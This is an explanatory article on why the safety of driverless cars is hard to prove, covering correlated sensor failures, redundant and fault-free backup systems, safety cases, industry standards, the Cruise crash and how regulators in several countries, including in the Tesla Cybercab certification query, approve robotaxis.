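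Sensors can compensate for each other in some conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. *VaLID* (2024) gives examples of camera-based networks detecting objects that a lidar-based one missed, although the lidar networks performed better overall. But *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites earlier work that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both cameras and lidar. A software fault can also freeze or delay data before the car combines its sensors' readings, which affects the result no matter how different the sensors are.

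Companies can look for weaknesses by comparing the sensors' detections. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this object by object for cameras and lidar, and relates the disagreements to the objects' attributes. Such comparisons cannot directly reveal objects that both systems miss, because then the systems agree that nothing is there. Suppose both detect 9,800 pedestrians, the camera alone detects another 100, and the lidar alone detects 100 more. If the systems fail independently, they have jointly missed about

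100 × 100 ÷ 9,800 ≈ 1 pedestrian

If the same cases are hard for all the systems, they could have missed 50 and produced the same log. Engineers need another source, such as people labelling the scene, to find out how many the systems missed.

Retraining can also undo a favourable result. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. However, it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly, and these made up nearly half of its remaining errors. The researchers warn that retraining a car's camera network could likewise remove its ability to detect objects that the lidar misses, so the camera and lidar together could perform worse even though the camera network had improved on average.

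### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Mobileye has developed two perception systems for its driverless cars, one that uses only cameras and one that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own description of the road. The company calls this "true redundancy" and argues that it makes the car safer and easier to validate.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly showing that a car's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros. In their 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed using redundant systems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Testing a whole perception system for a one-in-a-billion rate of dangerous errors would take about a billion examples. If three nearly independent systems voted, they argued, about 100,000 examples for each would be enough.

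They did not assume perfect independence. Their condition is that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

for some modest number c. In the example with 1% hard encounters, c is 100.

If two systems together may fail once in 100 million encounters and c is 1, each may fail once in 10,000. The method Gottschalk and colleagues describe then requires about 37,000 failure-free encounters per system for 95% confidence, whereas testing the pair directly takes 300 million. If c is 100, each system may fail only once in 100,000 and needs about 370,000 encounters. This is still far less testing than the direct approach requires, so the argument would hold even for strongly dependent failures if engineers knew c.

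Measuring c is difficult. To show that c is at most 100 for two systems that each fail once in 100,000 encounters, engineers must show that the systems fail together at most once in 100 million. By the rule of three, this takes 300 million encounters, which is the test the argument was meant to avoid. Engineers could shorten the test by concentrating on hard encounters, but they would have to know which encounters are hard for both systems and how often they occur.

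The physical differences between the sensors are a good reason to expect c to be lower than for two camera systems, especially in glare or darkness. They help much less with a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom neither a camera nor a lidar can detect until she steps out. Littlewood and colleagues add that using different physical principles does not make design faults in the processing independent. Two teams might train their networks on recordings from the same cities, and both sets of recordings might include too few people in wheelchairs.

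Each system must also be able to do the whole job alone. Lidar and radar can detect a pedestrian but not the colour of a traffic light, so the cameras have no equivalent backup for detecting red lights.

Finally, a shared planner or computer has to combine the two systems' outputs. If it fails dangerously once in a million encounters, the car cannot achieve one failure in 100 million, however good its perception is. If the car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, it will react to the false alarms of both. Requiring them to agree would reduce the false alarms, but the car would then hit anyone whom either system missed.

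### The Cruise crash

Cruise lost its licence in San Francisco after a crash on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car threw a woman from the next lane into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again.

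Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that a camera on the car's left side had recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs as the car first came to a stop, but it did not classify or track her as a pedestrian after the impact.

A second perception system would probably have struggled too. A robotaxi's sensors mainly monitor the road around the car, and most of the woman's body was beneath it. Networks trained to find people who are standing, walking or cycling would have had few examples of legs sticking out from under the car. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty of this situation was close to 1 for almost any system designed for ordinary traffic. If one emergency in 10,000 is like this, adding a third or fourth such system will not bring the joint failure rate below one in 10,000.

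A different backup would have kept the car from dragging her, even if the car had not detected her. This backup is a rule to stay put after any collision that might involve a person until a human has checked. Under such a rule, cars would sometimes block traffic after trivial bumps, and someone has to think of the hazard beforehand to write the rule.

### Counting on a backup with no faults

A guard that is very probably free of faults can be trusted without a long test. In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby published the general formula behind this:

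P(both fail) ≤ P(first system fails) × P(second system has a fault)

The formula pessimistically assumes that a faulty second system fails every time the first does. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the second system has a fault doesn't depend on what the car meets on the road. A pedestrian in dark clothes makes the first system more likely to fail, but has no effect on whether engineers left a fault in the second one months earlier. The formula therefore needs no term for the variance of difficulty.

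The formula can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a car meets a potentially fatal emergency every 100,000 miles. Showing directly that it is 100 times safer than human drivers takes 270,000 emergencies without a failure. If engineers can justify 99% confidence that a simple backup has no faults, the car can meet the same target even if its main system fails in one emergency in 900. Showing that the main system is that reliable takes only 2,700 emergencies without a failure, and engineers never have to observe the two systems failing together.

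Doubts about the two systems can still be linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams worked from the same wrong requirement, such as one that assumes people in the road are always upright. In that case, the main system fails in one emergency in 100 and the backup certainly has a fault. Otherwise, the main system fails in one in 10,000 and the backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault. The limit on the joint failure rate is then

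0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ + 0.01 × 10⁻² × 1 ≈ 10⁻⁴

An assessor who averaged each system's figures before multiplying them would get about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 46 times too low. Littlewood and Rushby recognised this problem. An assessor has to allow for such shared doubts separately.

The method suits a backup with a short, complete specification that engineers can verify, such as one that keeps a shuttle inside a fenced track or below a fixed speed. For a car on an ordinary street, the best candidate is a simple system that brakes for a solid obstacle directly ahead. But its requirements, sensors and code must all be faultless. Engineers must also account for the chance that the hardware breaks, and they can count the backup's benefit only in emergencies where braking is the right response.

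The method gives no benefit if the backup relies on a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Such a network almost certainly gets some images wrong, so its probability of having a fault is close to 1. The limit on the pair's failure rate is then about the same as the main system's rate. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers in which guards that use some AI are backed by simpler guards, down to one that engineers can build and check by conventional means. The multiplication can lower the limit only at that last layer, and only for the hazards it covers.

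## How safety cases and regulators deal with the missing proof

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers even though no maker could show in advance how rarely its cars would kill someone. Regulators have accepted other assurances instead. European authorities ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US federal regulator lets makers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors.

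### A small safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) points out that a claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Engineers therefore divide it into subclaims narrow enough for a test or analysis to settle. The table shows a small part of a safety case for a driverless taxi.

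| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi is acceptably safe on the mapped streets of one district, in dry weather, at up to 25 mph |
| First subclaim | It detects pedestrians in the road early enough to stop |
| Evidence | It detected the dummy in time in all 3,000 staged crossings |
| Second subclaim | It brakes whenever the local model contains a pedestrian in its path |
| Evidence | Engineers verified the braking code against this requirement |

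The argument has to explain why these subclaims, together with others about cyclists, junctions and breakdowns, are enough to justify the top claim.

Suppose a reviewer notices that all the dummies were adult-sized, and that the district has a primary school. An objection like this is called a *defeater*. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, distinguish objections that cast doubt on a claim from those that give reason to believe it is false. The reviewer's objection only casts doubt, because the taxi may detect children well. A recording of the taxi driving past a child it had failed to detect would show that the subclaim was false. The engineers could answer the reviewer by repeating the tests with child-sized dummies, or by narrowing the top claim to exclude the streets around the school.

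The people who write a safety case usually want the car approved, so they may overlook weaknesses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the safety case's claim.

In 2023 Waymo published an explanation of how it builds and reviews its safety case. The top claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and its engineers look for hazards in the design of the hardware and software, in the car's behaviour in traffic, and in the running of the service. Waymo did not publish all the evidence, so outsiders can judge the method but not whether the evidence supports the claim. An auditor with access to confidential documents could check more, and European approval depends on such audits.

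### Why weak evidence adds up slowly

A carmaker may concede that no single piece of evidence proves its car meets the target, but argue that all the evidence together does. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that combining evidence supports a stronger claim, but said it would still not be strong enough for ultra-high dependability.

Suppose a new car is equally likely to be very safe or ten times as dangerous as human drivers. It goes through simulation, track tests and an audit of its development. A safe car always passes all three, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the three checks are independent, a dangerous car passes them all with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. The chance that a car with three passes is dangerous is then

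0.008 ÷ (1 + 0.008) ≈ 0.8%

Three fairly weak checks have reduced the doubt from 50% to less than 1%. But that remaining doubt alone adds

0.008 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile

to the death rate an assessor should expect. This is about eight times the total allowed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers.

The checks are also unlikely to be independent, because the simulation, the track tests and the audit may all start from the same list of hazards. A car that is dangerous because of something missing from that list will probably pass all three if it passes one. In the worst case, 20% of dangerous cars pass all three, and a car that does so has a 17% chance (0.2 ÷ 1.2) of being dangerous. The expected death rate is then at least 1.7 times that of human drivers.

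In practice nobody knows the 20% figures either. Engineers have good reason to believe that careful development leaves fewer faults in a system, but they have no data showing how much it lowers failure rates that are already too low to measure.

Dividing a claim into subclaims also lets doubts accumulate. Suppose the top claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, it could be as low as 50%.

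Most safety cases don't include this arithmetic. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". Instead, reviewers often work on each objection until they judge that it no longer matters, then describe their confidence as "adequate". This is a good way to find gaps in an argument, but it doesn't give an estimate of deaths per mile.

### What the standards require

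ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a camera-processing computer freezing and causing a driverless taxi to hit a pedestrian. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could control it. These ratings determine how rigorously they must develop and check the relevant parts. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little about a frozen computer, so the requirements are strict. For the most critical functions, the standard includes a target of 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour, but it has no equivalent target for software design mistakes.

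ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing has broken but the system still falls short, such as when the perception network fails to recognise someone carrying a large box. According to Salako and Muhammad, it provides a framework for arguing that such weaknesses create no unreasonable risk, and it calls for measures during design, testing and operation. It leaves the maker to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much confidence the tests must provide.

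ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to components that use AI and gives guidance on arguing convincingly that they are safe. It can help a maker organise its evidence about the perception network, but it provides no way to calculate from the training data or the weights how often the network will miss a pedestrian.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no maximum death rate or minimum number of test miles. A maker could therefore follow all four standards without knowing whether its car is ten times safer than human drivers or only slightly safer. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues expect standards to have an important but indirect role in justifying how a system behaves.

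### The one-metre gap

A sound safety case can become wrong after a software update or a change in traffic. UL 4600 therefore requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that test whether particular claims in the case remain true.

Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the taxi comes within one metre of a pedestrian at most once in every 10,000 passes at more than 10 mph. If the fleet passes a million pedestrians a month at that speed, it should record no more than about 100 close passes. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 130. If the count reaches 160, the claim is almost certainly false, and the engineers have to find out why. Perhaps the latest software wrongly predicts that people at the kerb will stay there. The engineers can discover the problem within a month and before the taxi has hit anyone, whereas a change in the death rate would take years to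 show.

A company can also use indicators to test its safety case's assumptions about the world. If the case assumes that remote staff answer within ten seconds, the company can measure how often they take longer.

Like other records of near misses, the one-metre indicator leaves out any pedestrian the perception system fails to detect. The company could estimate how often this happens by using a separate sensor or having people review a random sample of recordings, but even then a good score on the indicator would not prove that the death rate is low.

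Bloomfield and Rushby see these indicators as a way to organise airlines' existing practice of reporting and investigating minor failures before they lead to a crash. They cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop, who helped develop the bootstrapping method. The model indicates that finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps running after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect.

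### Who has to show what

Countries differ in whether a maker needs permission before its cars go into service, and in the evidence it has to provide.

| Rules | What the maker must show | To whom | Failure rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The vehicle meets equipment standards | The maker certifies this itself, and NHTSA can investigate | None |
| UN rules, not yet in force | A safety case, audited safety management, test results and monitoring in service | An approval authority, in countries that approve cars before sale | No figure, but at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver |
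| EU | The car poses no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority | The maker chooses its own criteria |
| Britain | The car drives legally and safely without human attention | The government | No figure, but the aim is at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver |
| China | Satisfactory results at each stage of testing | City and national authorities | Permits do not depend on a proven death rate |

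The UN forum approved two sets of rules in June 2026. One is for countries where an authority approves cars before sale. The other is a global regulation that countries such as the US and China can adapt into their own law. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't adopt the text. The draft of the global regulation required that the car's driving not cause a collision, but set no measurable performance level.

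On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving countries six months to object to the approval regulation. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object, and otherwise cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

A competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but the death rate of careful drivers is unknown. Britain proposed in May that makers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

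Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. The government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

In China, companies typically test with a safety driver first, then without one, and then apply to charge passengers, all within areas the authorities designate. China's delegate told the UN forum that the corresponding national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds detail, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

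### A number in a footnote

The EU comes closest to requiring a maximum death rate. Under the European Commission's (2022) regulation, the maker has to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, using accident data and the performance of careful drivers where available. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example, but the maker may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

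At 30 mph, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 300 million miles, about a third of the rate for American human drivers. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this rate takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, according to Europalov, and the Commission plans to lift the limit first for cars that park themselves. If a maker registered 1,500 taxis every January and each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would need nearly three years to reach 30 million hours. The authority therefore has to approve the car long before the fleet has driven enough to confirm the rate.

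The Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC, describes several ways to estimate the risk sooner:

- Engineers can simulate many situations and weight the results by how often each occurs on real roads.
- They can rerun recorded journeys with the current software.
- They can divide the permitted failure rate among several weaknesses that cause harm only when they coincide.

The first two methods depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and the third works only if the weaknesses are largely independent. The JRC recommends supplementing such estimates with qualitative arguments. It also notes that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from overall accident data and does not reflect how well careful drivers perform.

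Besides reading the maker's calculations, the authority audits the company's safety management, spot-checks whether engineers did what the documents describe, and tests the car on tracks and roads. The maker can keep confidential material on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it. The application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the test results.

Some of the driving requirements are exact. At up to 60 km/h (37 mph), the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, for instance by a parked van, the car only has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h (12 mph). An inspector can test both requirements on a track in an afternoon, but passing a few tests is little evidence of how often the car would fail in traffic.

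The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to letting manufacturers define the criteria, arguing that authorities should set acceptable safety levels. A common criterion would prevent a manufacturer from choosing whichever measure makes its car look safest, but the death rate would be no easier to measure.

### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the company put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying that they met all applicable federal vehicle standards. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, notes that self-certification is normal in the US. The dispute is over whether a manufacturer can use it for a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

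NHTSA opened an audit query, a type of investigation, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and limits the query to the process and data behind the certification and related issues. In particular, the agency wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

One of the standards requires that a "foot control" operate the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath, and also asked about mirrors and whether the company had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla had to reply by 30 October. It responded publicly with one sentence, stating that the whole file was confidential business information.

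The query covers whether the Cybercab meets existing safety standards, not how often it fails to detect a pedestrian. The car could fail the audit for lacking a brake pedal, however well it drives. If Tesla's reading of the standards is correct, it could also pass despite driving dangerously. NHTSA is working on eight revisions to the standards, including one on brake pedals, but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

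Amazon's Zoox tried to self-certify a robotaxi without manual controls in 2022. After about two years of dispute with NHTSA, it agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the law limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, while Tesla would face no such limit if its certification stands.

NHTSA can investigate how a car drives, but it usually does so after the car is in use and a possible defect has come to light, as it did with Waymo cars' behaviour around school buses. It is also examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the human driver in time (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). States can impose their own restrictions, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the October 2023 crash.

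### Learning in service or testing on the public

Under all of these systems, some of the evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider learning by doing appropriate for some new technologies if society can tolerate the failures. Some faults in airliners also appear only in service. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A robotaxi company can react faster because it can stop all its cars remotely.

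But the comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. First, engineers cannot analyse a neural network as thoroughly as they analyse an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. Second, an airliner must be designed so that no single fault causes a catastrophe, and a fault will therefore often appear first in a less serious incident. In a car without an effective guard, one missed detection can kill someone, and that death may be the first sign of the fault.

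Critics who call the practice testing on the public are therefore right that it differs from ordinary airline service, and pedestrians cannot refuse to take part. But private testing could not cover the necessary distance, so the alternatives are to wait for much better validation methods or to limit the harm that early cars can do.

If a new robotaxi were twice as dangerous as human drivers and each car covered 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would cause one or two extra deaths a year, and a fleet of a million about 550. Axios reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs. The case for learning in service is reasonable for a small fleet that begins with good evidence and grows only as its record improves, but much weaker for a company that expands faster than it can learn whether its cars are safe.

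Outsiders also need enough information to tell which of these a company is doing. The EU's approval authorities can inspect a maker's evidence before its cars go into service, and the JRC suggests that makers tighten their criteria over time. In the US, no federal rule requires companies to publish a safety case or their mileage. Even if Tesla published all its answers about the Cybercab's certification, the public would still not know how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian.
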